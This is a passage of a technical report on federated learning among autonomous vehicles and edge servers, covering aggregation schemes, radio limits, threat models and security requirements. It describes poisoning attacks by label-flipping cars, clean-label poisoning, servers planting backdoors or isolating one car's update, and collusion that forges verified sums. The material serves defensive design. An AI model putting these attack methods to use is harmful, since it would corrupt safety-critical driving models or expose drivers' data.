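# Security and privacy requirements for federated learning among autonomous vehicles at the network edge

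## What is federated learning between vehicles and an edge server?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model across many devices that keep their own data. Each device trains a copy of the model on the data it has recorded, then sends a server only a model update, which is the change that training made to the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output). The server combines the updates into a new shared model and sends it back to the devices. Google coined the term and first applied the method to word prediction on Gboard, its phone keyboard, according to a survey by Chellapandi, Yuan and colleagues (2023), *Federated Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*.

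When the devices are cars, the server is often an edge server, a computer near the road in a roadside unit or a mobile base station. Part of the case for federated learning here is that a model update is much smaller than the raw data a car records. Chellapandi and colleagues estimate that one connected, automated car produces 20 to 40 terabytes of raw data a day. *Enabling Federated Object Detection for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives a rate of one gigabyte per second. The two figures agree if the car records for roughly six to eleven hours a day, which is closer to a taxi's use than a commuter's. NVIDIA's *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training* mentions a 200-megabyte model. A hundred updates of that size would total only as much data as the car records in 20 seconds.

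The other argument for federated learning is privacy, since camera footage and location records stay in the car. However, a model update can still leak information about the data used to compute it.

### The parties and the link

A typical design has four parties. The vehicles hold the data and train the model. The edge server chooses which vehicles take part, sends them the model and combines their updates. The cloud, meaning remote data centres, can merge the models of many edge servers, so that a car in one city benefits from data collected by cars in another. The manufacturer decides what kind of model the cars run and installs the software that trains it. A road authority or a mobile operator may run the edge server instead of the manufacturer, in which case the cars send their updates to a machine that the manufacturer does not control.

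Cars and the edge server communicate over a vehicle-to-infrastructure link, a radio connection that lasts only while the car is in range. This period, called the contact window, can end in the middle of a training round. Some designs remove the server, which is a single point of failure, and have neighbouring cars average their models with one another.

### One round of training

A round begins when the edge server sends the current model parameters to a set of vehicles. Each vehicle then trains the model on its own data, usually by stochastic gradient descent. The model makes predictions for a small batch of examples, and the software measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. A vehicle may repeat this process many times before it uploads anything, which reduces communication.

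Borazjani, Nadimi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Federated Foundation Models over Vehicular Networks* that it matters a good deal when a car does this work. An electric car at a charger has ample power, a steady connection and an idle computer, whereas a car in traffic needs its computer for perception and planning.

After training, the vehicle uploads its result and the server averages. The standard rule is federated averaging (FedAvg), which weights each vehicle by the amount of data it trained on:

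new model = (n₁ × w₁ + n₂ × w₂ + n₃ × w₃ + …) / n

Here w₁ stands for the parameters that vehicle 1 ends up with, n₁ for the number of examples it used, and n for the total number of examples across the participating vehicles. Take a model with a single parameter, whose current value is 1.0, and three vehicles:

| Vehicle | Examples | Share of the data | Parameter after training | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
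| A | 100 | 0.1 | 1.6 | +0.6 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | 1.2 | +0.2 |
| C | 600 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

The new value is 0.1 × 1.6 + 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.06. An unweighted average would be 1.23, because vehicle A, with a tenth of the data, would count as much as vehicle C. The server can get the same result by computing the weighted average of the updates, 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and adding it to the old value. It repeats this calculation for every parameter in the model, and a real model may have millions. In the basic scheme, the server does not check the example counts that vehicles report.

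If every vehicle took one training step over all its data, the weighted average of the resulting models would match one step of ordinary training on the pooled data. This is because each vehicle moves its copy of the model against its own gradient (the direction in which the error rises fastest), and the weighted average of those gradients is the gradient over all the examples. With many local steps, the results no longer match. Each copy drifts towards whatever suits the roads its own vehicle has driven on, and the average of these copies may not suit any vehicle particularly well. FedProx, a widely used variant, adds a penalty during local training for moving away from the shared model.

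Averaging also requires every vehicle to run the same model, because the server can only average a parameter with its counterparts from other vehicles. A carmaker's cars from different years may not meet this requirement if their computers and sensors differ.

### When the server changes the model

Vehicles finish local training at different times. In synchronous training, the server waits for every vehicle it chose, so the slowest one determines how long the round takes. *Real-time end-to-end federated learning* (2021), an automotive case study, criticised this as inflexible where surroundings change quickly and hardware varies. A common remedy is to invite about 30% more devices than the round needs and end the round once enough have replied. Nguyen, Rabbat and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation*, object that this wastes the slower devices'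 work and biases the selection. Among vehicles, the bias would favour those with fast computers and good reception.

Asynchronous training does away with the wait. In its purest form the server changes the model every time an update arrives. FedAsync, which Xie and colleagues published in 2019, uses this rule:

new model = (1 − a) × old model + a × the vehicle's model

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight each arriving report gets. Suppose the three vehicles above all downloaded the value 1.0, and a is 0.2. Vehicle A arrives first and moves the model to 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 1.6 = 1.12. Vehicle B then moves it to 0.8 × 1.12 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 1.136, and vehicle C to 0.8 × 1.136 + 0.2 × 0.9, or about 1.089. In the reverse order, the result would be about 1.139. The result depends on the order of arrival, with later reports counting more, and no longer depends on the amount of data behind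 each report.

Vehicle C's report is also out of date, because C trained from the value 1.0 and the server had changed the model twice by the time the report arrived. Staleness is the number of times the shared model has changed since a vehicle downloaded its copy. It is 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. A stale update corrects the errors of a model that is no longer in use. The server can compensate by lowering a as staleness rises. For instance, dividing a by one plus the staleness would cut C's weight from 0.2 to about 0.07.

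FedBuff, proposed by Nguyen and colleagues, falls between the two. Vehicles start and finish in their own time, but the server holds their updates in a buffer until it has K of them. It then averages them, multiplies the average by a step size and applies the result to the model. With K = 2 and a step size of 1, the arrival of A and B would move the model from 1.0 to 1.4, and C's update would wait in the buffer for the next arrival. With a buffer this small, two unrepresentative cars can change the model a lot. In the experiments, K = 10 worked well on every benchmark without tuning.

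A buffered model changes less often, so updates go stale more slowly. If updates are at most 30 versions old with K = 1, they will be at most 3 versions old with K = 10.

Nguyen and colleagues found FedBuff 3.3 times more efficient than synchronous training and up to 2.5 times more efficient than FedAsync. Synchronous training gained little from extra devices in their tests, where increasing the number training at once from 100 to 1,000 cut the number of rounds by less than half. The size of FedBuff's gain may not carry over to vehicles, because they had populations of up to millions of devices in mind and one roadside unit may seldom have hundreds of cars training at the same moment. FedBuff's compatibility with secure aggregation does carry over. Secure aggregation is cryptography that reveals the sum of the updates but no single update, so it provides no privacy when the server handles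 updates one at a time, but it works with FedBuff because the buffer combines several updates.

### Asynchronous training and asynchronous networks

The word "asynchronous" has different meanings for training and for networks. Asynchronous training is a design choice about when the server updates the model. In an asynchronous network, messages can take any length of time to arrive, and the designer has to accept this. The server therefore cannot distinguish a vehicle that has stopped from one whose message is late, even with a timeout.

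Training in rounds is possible even over a network that doesn't guarantee a maximum delay. If ten vehicles start a round and at most three can fail, the server can close the round after the seventh reply without using a timer. A server can also run FedAsync or FedBuff when delays are bounded.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that FedBuff converges, meaning that it settles towards a point where further training changes little, but their proof assumes that staleness has a maximum. An asynchronous network does not guarantee one, since the server may change the model any number of times while a message is in transit. The designer has to impose a limit for the proof to apply, for example by discarding updates more than a set number of versions old.

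### What the models are for

Much of the research concerns perception. An object detector finds pedestrians, vehicles and signs in camera images and draws a box around each. It improves when trained on places and weather that no single car encounters. *Sense4FL* (2025) addresses a problem specific to moving vehicles, which is that the data a car can contribute depends on where it will drive, and the server has only uncertain information about its route. Its algorithm selects which vehicles take part and where they collect data, so that the combined training data resembles data from the whole area. *FedE2E* (2026) applies federated learning to end-to-end driving, in which one model turns sensor input into driving decisions.

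Driver monitoring suits federated learning because its raw data are pictures of people inside their own cars. *FedADAS* (2026) trains models to recognise yawning and uses distillation, which lets each car run a different model design. Each vehicle runs its model on the same public, unlabelled images and shares the predictions, but not the model's parameters, and the other vehicles' models learn from those predictions.

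Routing benefits from traffic forecasts. Borazjani and colleagues describe transport authorities and ride-hailing operators in different regions training a shared model, each using its own traffic records, to manage congestion and time signals. They also expect federated learning to move to foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that a central operator trains first. A car could not retrain an entire foundation model, so it would train and upload only a small added module.

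### How far the practice has got

Most of the evidence comes from simulation. *Always Evolving* (2026) reviewed 61 studies of federated learning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on industrial embedded systems, a category broader than vehicles. It found that 66% relied on simulation and 18% used physical hardware. Among the vehicle papers, *Sense4FL* simulated its vehicles on nuImages, a set of recorded driving images, and Borazjani and colleagues divided recordings from the Waymo Open Dataset among 20 simulated vehicles. *FedADAS* instead trained on NVIDIA Jetson boards, small computers that could fit in a car, and its evaluation included up to 115 participants.

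Some of the work closest to a carmaker comes from Sweden, where the research institute RISE and Zenseact, a company that develops driving software, published a study of object detection in 2026. RISE introduces the study in *Cars that learn from each other to detect road hazards*. The study covers how cars can train a detector together without sending images to a data centre, and how knowledge can pass from one generation of cars to the next, where plain averaging fails. RISE illustrates it with an image from ZOD, Zenseact's public dataset of recorded driving, which suggests that the study used recorded data. This is weak evidence, and it is unconfirmed whether any car trained a model on board.

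The projects around the study suggest that road trials are still at an early stage. RISE's *DREAM* project, with Zenseact among its partners, is to collect a large dataset with a fleet of sensor-equipped vehicles. Nobody labels the images a car records, a problem that simulations on labelled datasets can overlook. The project therefore uses self-supervised learning, in which the model learns mainly from unlabelled data. It runs until August 2027, and its entry on the website of Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency that funds it, lists testbed deployment and real-world validation among the planned activities.

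An earlier project, which Zenseact led from January 2023 to June 2026, aimed to train models on board vehicles. Vinnova's *Federated Fleet Learning* entry describes this aim but reports no results. According to AI Sweden's *Federated Fleet Learning* page, the experiments were to use the development fleet of Zenseact and Volvo Cars, so any results would have come from engineering vehicles rather than customers' cars.

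Federated learning is already used in production to train driving models, but the training happens in data centres rather than in cars. For more than a year, NVIDIA has run a platform that trains these models on data from several countries without moving the data across borders. About 30 data scientists use it, and it has produced a dozen models, most of them equal to or better than models trained in one country. The platform has two participants, each a data-centre training system with a very large store of data, and the server takes updates from one at a time.

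Carmakers can also learn from their fleets without federated learning. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic emergency braking model trained on as many as a billion short windows of fleet driving data and deployed to hundreds of thousands of vehicles. One model labels the data and a second learns from the labels; the paper's summary of the method doesn't mention training on board the vehicles. No production fleet of customers' cars that trains through federated learning, with or without edge servers, has been found so far, though a manufacturer could be running one without having announced it.

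## How does training over moving vehicles differ from training in a data centre?

Most large models train inside one data centre, where a single company owns the machines, the data and the network between them. Federated learning departs from this arrangement to varying degrees. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes cross-silo training, in which a few organisations each use their own data centre, from cross-device training, in which very large numbers of phones or other small devices take part. NVIDIA's cross-border platform is cross-silo.

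Cars are more like phones than data-centre machines, but a roadside unit has far fewer devices to pick from than a phone project does. According to Avent and colleagues, a typical phone project draws on at least a million devices, picks 50 to 5,000 of them for each round and seldom uses the same phone twice. *FedPGT* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated averages of 5 to 25 cars in range of a unit. A commuter's car may also pass the same unit every morning, so it could be picked repeatedly. A phone can wait until it is idle and on Wi-Fi, whereas a car that depends on a roadside unit has to take part while it is driving past.

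In the table below, the numbers of participants in data centres come from Avent and colleagues.

| | Inside one data centre | Between organisations' data centres | Between vehicles and an edge server | Security consequence for vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1 to 1,000 machines | 2 to 100 organisations | Tens in range, from a fleet of perhaps millions | Each update has few others to hide among, and one false update has a large share of the average |
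| Identity | Known machines | Known organisations, often under contract | Cars with digital keys, whose owners are strangers to the server's operator | The server must check who sent an update without building a record of where that car has been |
| Link | Very fast internal network | Fixed lines | Shared radio, for seconds at a time | Anyone nearby can listen or jam, and extra messages use up scarce time |
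| Availability | Almost constant | Almost constant | Only during a contact window | The server cannot tell a car that has left from an attacker that has gone silent |
| Computing power | Many accelerators | Many accelerators | One on-board computer, needed for driving | Heavy cryptography competes with perception and planning |
| Owner of the server | The owner of the data | A participant or an agreed host | Carmaker, road authority or mobile operator | Cars need protection from the server as well as from each other |
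| Physical exposure | Guarded building | Guarded buildings | Cars in private hands, units in roadside cabinets | An attacker can take a device apart to extract keys or alter its software |

In a data centre, any machine can read any part of the dataset, so if one breaks down, another can take over its work. When a car drives out of range, the other cars cannot do the same, because the examples it recorded leave with it.

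### How much fits into a contact window

*Vehicle Selection and Resource Optimization for Federated Learning in Vehicular Edge Computing*, by Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, requires a car to finish both local training and the upload before it leaves the coverage area. It calculates the time available by dividing the distance the car has left in coverage by its speed. A car entering a 600-metre stretch of coverage at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) has 30 seconds.

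A channel of 6 megabits per second carries 180 megabits, or 22.5 megabytes (MB), in 30 seconds. If 20 cars share it equally, each can send about 1.1 MB. ResNet-18, a small and widely used image-recognition network, has 11.7 million parameters. At the usual 32 bits per parameter, an update for a model of that size takes up 47 MB, about 42 times one car's share. Sending a single bit per parameter, which indicates only whether the server should move it up or down, would reduce the update to 1.5 MB, still more than one car's share.

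Downloading the model is also a problem. Even if the roadside unit broadcasts it once to all the cars, 47 MB takes 62 seconds at 6 Mbit/s, twice the contact window. Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Yan and colleagues include the download time in their calculations.

The data rate in this sum is a standard setting, but the coverage is generous. Salehi, Aras and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Private Federated Reinforcement Learning with Post-Quantum Authentication for Vehicular Networks*, simulated 802.11p, a form of Wi-Fi for vehicles, at 6 Mbit/s. In one of their tests, only 3% of attempts to upload about 114 kilobytes succeeded when they began 125 to 150 metres from the unit. A usable radius of 150 metres would give at most 300 metres of road and 15 seconds of coverage. Xiao and colleagues' settings don't help establish a realistic figure, because they list a coverage diameter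 of 10 metres, which a car at their mean speed of 13 metres per second crosses in under a second.

The simulated cars sent data much more slowly than 6 Mbit/s. The median successful upload of 114 kilobytes took 2.54 seconds, a rate of less than 0.4 Mbit/s. Lost packets and repeat transmissions presumably explain much of the gap. At that rate, a car with the channel to itself for 30 seconds could send less than 1.4 MB, which is too little for even the one-bit update.

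A current 5G link is faster, though much less so for uploads than for downloads. Zhang, Sleder and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Data Compression on Downstream AI Tasks*, measured commercial 5G networks in the United States and found uploads 8 to 15 times slower than downloads. Almost 70% of the upload measurements were below 10 Mbit/s, 80% were below 20 and 90% were below 40. The same 30 seconds then give:

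| Link | Total upload in 30 s | Share of each of 20 cars | Can one car alone send 47 MB? | Can 20 cars each send 1.5 MB? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 802.11p, 6 Mbit/s | 22.5 MB | 1.1 MB | No | No |
| 5G, 10 Mbit/s | 37.5 MB | 1.9 MB | No | Yes |
| 5G, 20 Mbit/s | 75 MB | 3.8 MB | Yes | Yes |
| 5G, 40 Mbit/s | 150 MB | 7.5 MB | Yes | Yes |

A single car needs about 12.5 Mbit/s to send the full update in time, and at least two-thirds of the measurements fell below that rate. The table also treats each measured rate as the total capacity shared by 20 cars, which is a guess. *Can the Cloud Drive?* (2026), a study of running driving software on remote servers, identifies how many cars can share a cell's uplink as the question that matters for deployment.

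On a mobile network, however, a car can stay in contact with an edge server for more than 30 seconds if the base stations it passes all connect to that server. Each station hands the car over to the next, and the upload can continue. If each station has its own server, the handover ends the contact, much as leaving a roadside unit would.

### Sending less, or sending later

For foundation models, Borazjani and colleagues propose training only a small added module, which shrinks the update. FedPGT, the method of Yan and colleagues, instead makes an unfinished upload useful. Each car sends the largest entries of its update first, and the roadside unit uses whatever has arrived when the round ends. In a model of 11.7 million parameters, each entry takes 32 bits for its value and 24 bits to identify the parameter. A share of 1.1 MB would therefore hold about 160,000 entries, or 1.4% of the update.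 That can still be useful, because a few large entries account for much of a typical update and each further entry adds less.

Yan and colleagues tested FedPGT in simulated city traffic. At 5 metres per second it did about as well as the alternatives, since cars had time to finish uploading. At 25 metres per second every method got worse, but those that discard incomplete uploads lost far more than FedPGT. FedPGT improved accuracy by 3.65% over the rival methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and cut the average error in predicted positions by 12.66% on Argoverse, a set of recorded traffic movements. Partial uploads complicate the cryptography, however, because cars send different entries, and protocols for adding up updates without reading them usually require every car to fill the same positions.

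The simplest remedy is to delay the upload until the car is parked. On home Wi-Fi, the car has hours instead of seconds to send 47 MB, which is a small upload. The update then arrives late, which matters for a model of today's traffic but much less for one that recognises pedestrians. Cars that park on the street, out of reach of their owners' Wi-Fi, would rarely contribute.

### Weighting updates by delay

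An early attempt to adapt asynchronous training to moving vehicles came from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mobility-Aware Asynchronous Federated Learning for Edge-Assisted Vehicular Networks*. Their scheme estimates two delays for each car:

- The upload delay is the size of the model divided by the data rate, which depends on how far the car is from the roadside unit at that moment.
- The training delay is the number of examples multiplied by the processor cycles each one needs, divided by the processor's speed.

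Each delay, in seconds, becomes a weight that shrinks as the delay grows:

weight = 0.9^(delay − 1)

The car multiplies its trained model by both weights and uploads the result. The roadside unit then averages it with the old model:

new model = 0.5 × old model + 0.5 × (upload weight × training weight × vehicle's model)

A three-second upload has a weight of 0.81 and two seconds of training has a weight of 0.9, so together they multiply the car's model by about 0.73.

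The weights scale the parameters themselves, and the share of the old model does not rise to compensate, so the effect differs from giving a late model less influence. Suppose a parameter stands at 1.0 and a car's training raises it to 1.2. With the weights above, the new shared value is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.73 × 1.2, or about 0.94, which is lower than before even though the car's training raised the parameter. If the server had reduced the mixing number instead, as in FedAsync with a staleness penalty, the value would have risen to about 1.07.

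Wang and colleagues simulated ten cars driving at 20 metres per second and training on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Their scheme's final accuracy, averaged over three runs, was higher than that of plain asynchronous training. Accuracy fell when the old model's share exceeded 0.5, and fell sharply at 0.9.

The simulation barely tests the effect of movement, though. It sets the model's size at 5,000 bits, enough for about 156 parameters at full precision and far below what an image network normally needs. With the stated radio settings, uploading a model this small takes a few thousandths of a second wherever the car is, so the upload weight stays at about 1.11. The training weight did vary, from about 1.04 for the car with 6,000 images to 0.92 for the car with 39,750, so the car with the most data counted least. The allowance for mobility therefore probably did not produce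 the gain in accuracy.

### A simulation of traffic and radio together

Salehi and colleagues provide much better evidence on communication, because their cars' movements determined what the radio could deliver. They coupled SUMO, a traffic simulator, with ns-3, which simulates individual data packets. Fifty cars trained a model that chooses routes through traffic while driving through a network of ten junctions with one roadside unit. The model has 29,653 parameters, and ResNet-18 has about 400 times as many.

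In each round, the cars downloaded the model on one drive, trained it, and uploaded their updates on another. The unit sent a short signal, called a beacon, every tenth of a second, and a car could join the queue for a transfer after receiving at least three of the last five. The unit handled one transfer at a time, and waiting cars that lost contact left the queue. Only cars that had received the current model could upload. The unit counted an update after checking its digital signature, which shows who sent the message and that nobody has altered it.

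The experiment compared ordinary 32-bit updates, sent without privacy protection, with one-bit updates that include random noise for privacy:

| | 32 bits per parameter | One bit per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a signed upload | 113.76 kilobytes | 8.65 kilobytes |
| Upload attempts that succeeded | 32.5% | 96.3% |
| Uploads delivered in the end, after retries | 75.7% | 99.4% |
| Median time of a successful upload | 2.54 s | 0.25 s |
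| Cars that received the current model | 51.8% | 53.3% |
| Verified updates per round, from 50 cars | 19.6 | 26.5 |

One-bit updates cut the size of a signed upload by 92.4%, a 13-fold reduction. The parameters shrink 32-fold, but the signature and descriptive data stay the same size. The parameters take up 3.7 of the reduced upload's 8.65 kilobytes.

With uploads this small, the download limited how many cars could take part. It stayed at 32 bits per parameter and reached only 53.3% of the 50 cars. Of those, 99.4% completed their uploads, which gives the 26.5 updates. Nearly all the missing cars had therefore dropped out before they could start to upload. Full-precision downloads also kept the reduction in total traffic to about 34%.

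More updates did not lead to better routes than the unprotected baseline. Travel time averaged 167 seconds with the best one-bit method and 153 seconds with 32-bit updates. The privacy noise is a likely reason, although results varied so much between runs that the gap may be due to chance.

Conditions were also easier than on many real roads, with speed limits of 10 to 15 metres per second (36 to 54 km/h) and no radio interference from other traffic. A perception model hundreds of times larger would be far harder to send over the same link.

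### What security costs in participants

The best one-bit method in this experiment relies on a secret that the cars share but keep hidden from the roadside unit. To set it up, one car sends the secret to the other 49 through the unit, each of them confirms, and the first car announces that the group is complete. Because the unit relays every message, setup requires 246 successful transfers. This took three to nine extra drives before training could begin. With a bulkier type of signature, it took 19, one short of the limit of 20. That signature also increased the size of the one-bit upload to 23 kilobytes and reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 97% to 48%.

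The cars do this once per group but have to start again whenever its membership changes, which happens every few seconds at a real roadside unit. Protocols that survive dropouts have to cope with these changes, and their messages also take up contact time.

Delays exclude more fast cars than slow ones from a training round. If cars are evenly spaced along 600 metres of road when a round begins and each needs 10 seconds to complete its part, 83% of those travelling at 10 metres per second can finish before leaving that stretch, compared with 67% at 20 metres per second and 50% at 30. If a security protocol adds five seconds, these figures fall to 75%, 50% and 25%, so the round loses a tenth of its participants travelling at 10 metres per second and half of those travelling at 30.

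The cars that drop out are therefore not a random sample, and their data differs from the other cars' data. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) notes that a device's availability may correlate with the data it holds. On roads the link is direct, since fast cars record fast roads. Large updates also exclude cars that pass the unit only at a distance. In the test where 32-bit upload attempts from 125 to 150 metres almost always failed, one-bit attempts from the same distance always succeeded.

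Some selection rules bias which cars contribute to training. *Digital Twin-Enabled Mobility-Aware Cooperative Caching in Vehicular Edge Computing* (2026) selects only cars whose predicted time in coverage exceeds their training and upload time. This avoids wasted work, but it favours slow cars, short training runs and good reception. Xiao and colleagues also exclude cars whose images are too blurred, and blur rises with speed. Under their settings, the limit excludes any car that passes stationary objects at more than about 63 km/h, roughly a sixth of their simulated traffic. Blurred images are poor training data, but a detector for fast roads needs images from those roads.

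Borazjani and colleagues warn that such selection can pull the shared model away from its intended objective. They tested participation rates from 25% to 100%, and their method outperformed the alternatives at every rate. However, the participation rate sets only how many cars take part, not which ones, so these tests provide little evidence about the bias. A server could give extra weight to the kinds of car that seldom finish, although this would not make up for cars that never finish. It would also need to know the cars' speeds and routes, which federated learning should keep private.

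A malicious car can avoid these losses by parking beside the roadside unit and completing every round. Say 5 of 50 cars are malicious and always finish, while the honest cars finish about 39% of the time, as the cars with 32-bit updates did in the simulation. The attackers then supply 5 of roughly 23 updates, so 10% of the cars contribute 22% of the average.

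## Which attackers and failures must the system withstand?

A threat model lists the parties that can harm the shared model or its users, such as a malicious car parked beside a roadside unit, and what each party can see and do, so that a designer can check a protocol against it. It includes breakdowns as well as attacks, because the two can look the same in a moving network. In the table below, a "curious" (honest-but-curious) party follows the protocol but tries to learn private information from what it receives.

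| Party | What it sees | What it can change | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Radio traffic, usually encrypted, with its timing and size | Can jam the link, replay old messages or try to join under a false identity | Knowledge of which cars took part; disruption |
| Curious vehicle | Each shared model and any messages the protocol sends it | Nothing | Hints about other cars' data |
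| Lying vehicle | The same as a curious vehicle | Its data, labels, update, example count and claims about its hardware | A model that errs where the attacker wants, or a finished model for little work |
| Curious edge server | Who takes part and when, and any update that arrives without cryptographic protection | Nothing | Information about what cars recorded and where they drove |
| Dishonest edge server | The same as a curious edge server | The model it sends out, the choice of cars, the sum and the list of contributors | One car's update, a model with hidden flaws, lower computing costs or an advantage for one brand |
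| Failed vehicle | Nothing new | Leaves its part of the round unfinished | Nothing |
| Failed edge server | Nothing new | Stops the round and may lose the updates it holds | Nothing |

### What lying vehicles can do

A car that mistakes standing water for dry road may brake too late. Liu and Papadimitratos (2026), in *FedTrident*, simulated an attack that causes this mistake, using a million-image dataset from cameras mounted on cars. It is a form of poisoning, which means sending false data or updates to damage or steer the shared model. Of 100 simulated vehicles, 30 changed the labels on some of their training images, for example from "water" to "dry", and then trained as usual. The server picked 20 vehicles at random in each of 60 rounds. With ResNet-18 and plain averaging, the results were:

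| Error the attackers wanted | How often it occurred without the attack | With the attack | Overall accuracy without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water read as dry | 5.84% | 30.85% | 85.26% | 72.83% |
| Gravel read as asphalt | 3.07% | 44.13% | 80.36% | 70.17% |
| Severely uneven read as smooth | 9.93% | 50.34% | 74.65% | 69.14% |

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the damage this attack does. In the unevenness task, accuracy fell by less than six points, but the model began classifying half of all severely uneven roads as smooth. The attack takes little skill because the attacker changes only labels. Identity checks don't stop it because the attackers are registered cars with valid keys.

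An attacker is unlikely to control 30% of a large fleet, but at a roadside unit with 20 cars in range, 30% is only six cars. Merging the models of many edge servers in the cloud would dilute the damage from one site.

Some attacks hardly change a model's accuracy. Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026), in *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, trained a model to detect false messages among the short safety broadcasts that tell nearby cars a vehicle's position and speed. The attackers altered a tenth of the genuine messages in their own training data to resemble false ones, but kept the label "genuine". As more vehicles did this, the model accepted more false messages with the same pattern, while its accuracy on unaltered messages stayed nearly constant. An attacker could then report a car that does not exist. The vehicles in this simulation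 averaged models with their neighbours, so malicious vehicles remain a threat even without an edge server.

### What a dishonest server can do

According to Zhou's *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026), a server may cheat to save computing time, extract private data or plant a backdoor (a hidden flaw that a chosen input triggers). It can plant the backdoor in the initial model, before there is any sum to check.

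Secure aggregation does not protect a car's update from a server that manipulates what the cars compute. In *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) demonstrated an attack in which the server sends the correct model to one target and an altered model to every other car. Training the altered model produces an update of zero, whatever data a car holds. Suppose the target is vehicle A from the earlier example, whose update was +0.6. Secure aggregation still reveals only the sum, but the sum is 0.6 + 0 + 0, which is A's update. Adding more cars does not help, because each one adds zero.

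Secure aggregation can also fail if cars do not know who the other participants are. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes a server that replaces the other cars' public keys with keys it generated itself. Each car uses these keys to create the random masks that hide its updates, so the server can compute the masks and remove them. Keeping out impostors therefore protects privacy as well as the model.

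A server can also run training correctly and then alter the finished model. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) tested this on question-answering language models. Participants could detect a large alteration by comparing the size of the final change with earlier ones, but they could not detect an alteration that stayed within the usual range.

### Distrust in both directions

Some participants may cheat without intending to damage the model. In *Nautilus*, a framework for training across vehicles, roadside units and the cloud, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) describe distrust between vehicles and roadside units. A roadside unit may favour certain vehicle brands when it assigns work, discard updates selectively or later deny having given instructions. It may also tell a car to compress its update too heavily, then blame the car's connection for the poor result. A vehicle may free-ride by claiming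 weak hardware to get a lighter task, or by sending a nearly empty update, while still receiving the finished model.

Uploads from moving cars often fail even when nobody is cheating, which makes cheating by either the server or the cars harder to detect. Unless the server acknowledges the updates it receives, a car cannot tell whether its update was discarded or lost in transmission. The server also cannot distinguish a car that skips assigned training from an old car that is slow. Nautilus records the server's schedule in advance and spot-checks whether cars did their assigned work, but a car that did all its training on false labels would pass.

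### Four meanings of "Byzantine"

In distributed computing, a Byzantine participant is one that deviates from the protocol in any way, including by lying or stopping. Papers on federated learning often use the word more narrowly. Del Pozzo, Desreumaux and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks*, separate four meanings:

- A privacy-Byzantine party breaks the rules to learn private information, for example by pooling secrets with others or manipulating the shares that protect an update.
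- An integrity-Byzantine party corrupts the sum by sending malformed numbers or adding incorrectly.
- A model-Byzantine party sends a correctly formed update that damages the model, as the cars with false labels do.
- A fully Byzantine party can do all of this, and can also halt, leave out messages or tell different recipients different things.

A claim of Byzantine tolerance also needs to specify which parties it covers. The design of Del Pozzo and colleagues tolerates fully Byzantine servers if they make up less than a third of the total, so it needs at least four servers to tolerate one that is Byzantine. It assumes that clients, here the vehicles, may be curious or stop responding but are never dishonest, so even a single car with false labels is outside its threat model. *FedTrident* assumes dishonest vehicles and a trusted server, so neither design covers a system where both vehicles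 and servers may be dishonest.

Del Pozzo and colleagues also require that fewer than a quarter of clients stop permanently. In Salehi and colleagues' routing simulation, nearly half of the cars delivered no update in an average round, even with one-bit uploads. Those cars exceed the limit if they count as stopped, and if they count as slow instead, a round may have to wait until they drive past again.

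### Why collusion needs a separate assumption

A scheme may withstand a dishonest server and curious vehicles, yet fail when one vehicle helps the server. Weng, Weng and colleagues (2020), in *SecEL*, designed a scheme for autonomous vehicles in which every vehicle holds the same secret number, s. Each vehicle sends a masked update and a tag, and the server adds up the masked updates to get c₁ and the tags to get c₂. The vehicles accept the result if

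s × c₂ + c₁ = K

where K is a value that they reconstruct together from their own secrets. A server that does not know s cannot alter c₁ and adjust c₂ to match, except by a lucky guess.

Suppose one vehicle tells the server that s is 5. If the honest totals are c₁ = 30 and c₂ = 4, then K is 5 × 4 + 30 = 50. The server adds 10 to c₁ and subtracts 2 from c₂. The check gives 5 × 2 + 40 = 50, so every vehicle accepts a sum that is wrong by 10. The real scheme works with remainders after division by a large prime, but the same attack works there. SecEL avoids the problem only by assuming that no vehicle would leak s.

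Zhou states a similar limit for a two-server scheme. Users who collude with one server cannot expose other users' updates but can help forge the result, and Zhou places such forgery out of scope. *λ-SecAgg* (2023) borrows a verification method, VerSA, that also requires the server and users not to collude.

This assumption is hard to defend for vehicle networks because the server's operator can register its own car. A carmaker that runs the server also controls the software in its customers' cars.

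Collusion and dropouts can also count toward the same limit. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which a small group of users helps the server remove the masks from the sum. Fewer than a third of these helpers, in total, may drop out or collude. With 30 helpers, the limit is nine, so if eight drive away, only one other may collude with the server.

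### Eight testable requirements

These threats lead to eight requirements. Each needs a stated limit on how many parties may cheat, fail or collude at once.

1. Update privacy. The server and its allies learn nothing about a car's update beyond what the sum reveals, and every sum includes a minimum number of honest cars. The system fails if a tester acting as the server can tell when two honest cars have swapped updates, since swapping leaves the sum unchanged. The test should span many rounds, because sums from different rounds can together expose a participant if the groups are badly chosen, as *Armadillo* (2025) notes.
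2. Correct sum. The result equals the sum of the updates that the listed cars sent. The system fails if a tester changes one number in the result and the cars still accept it.
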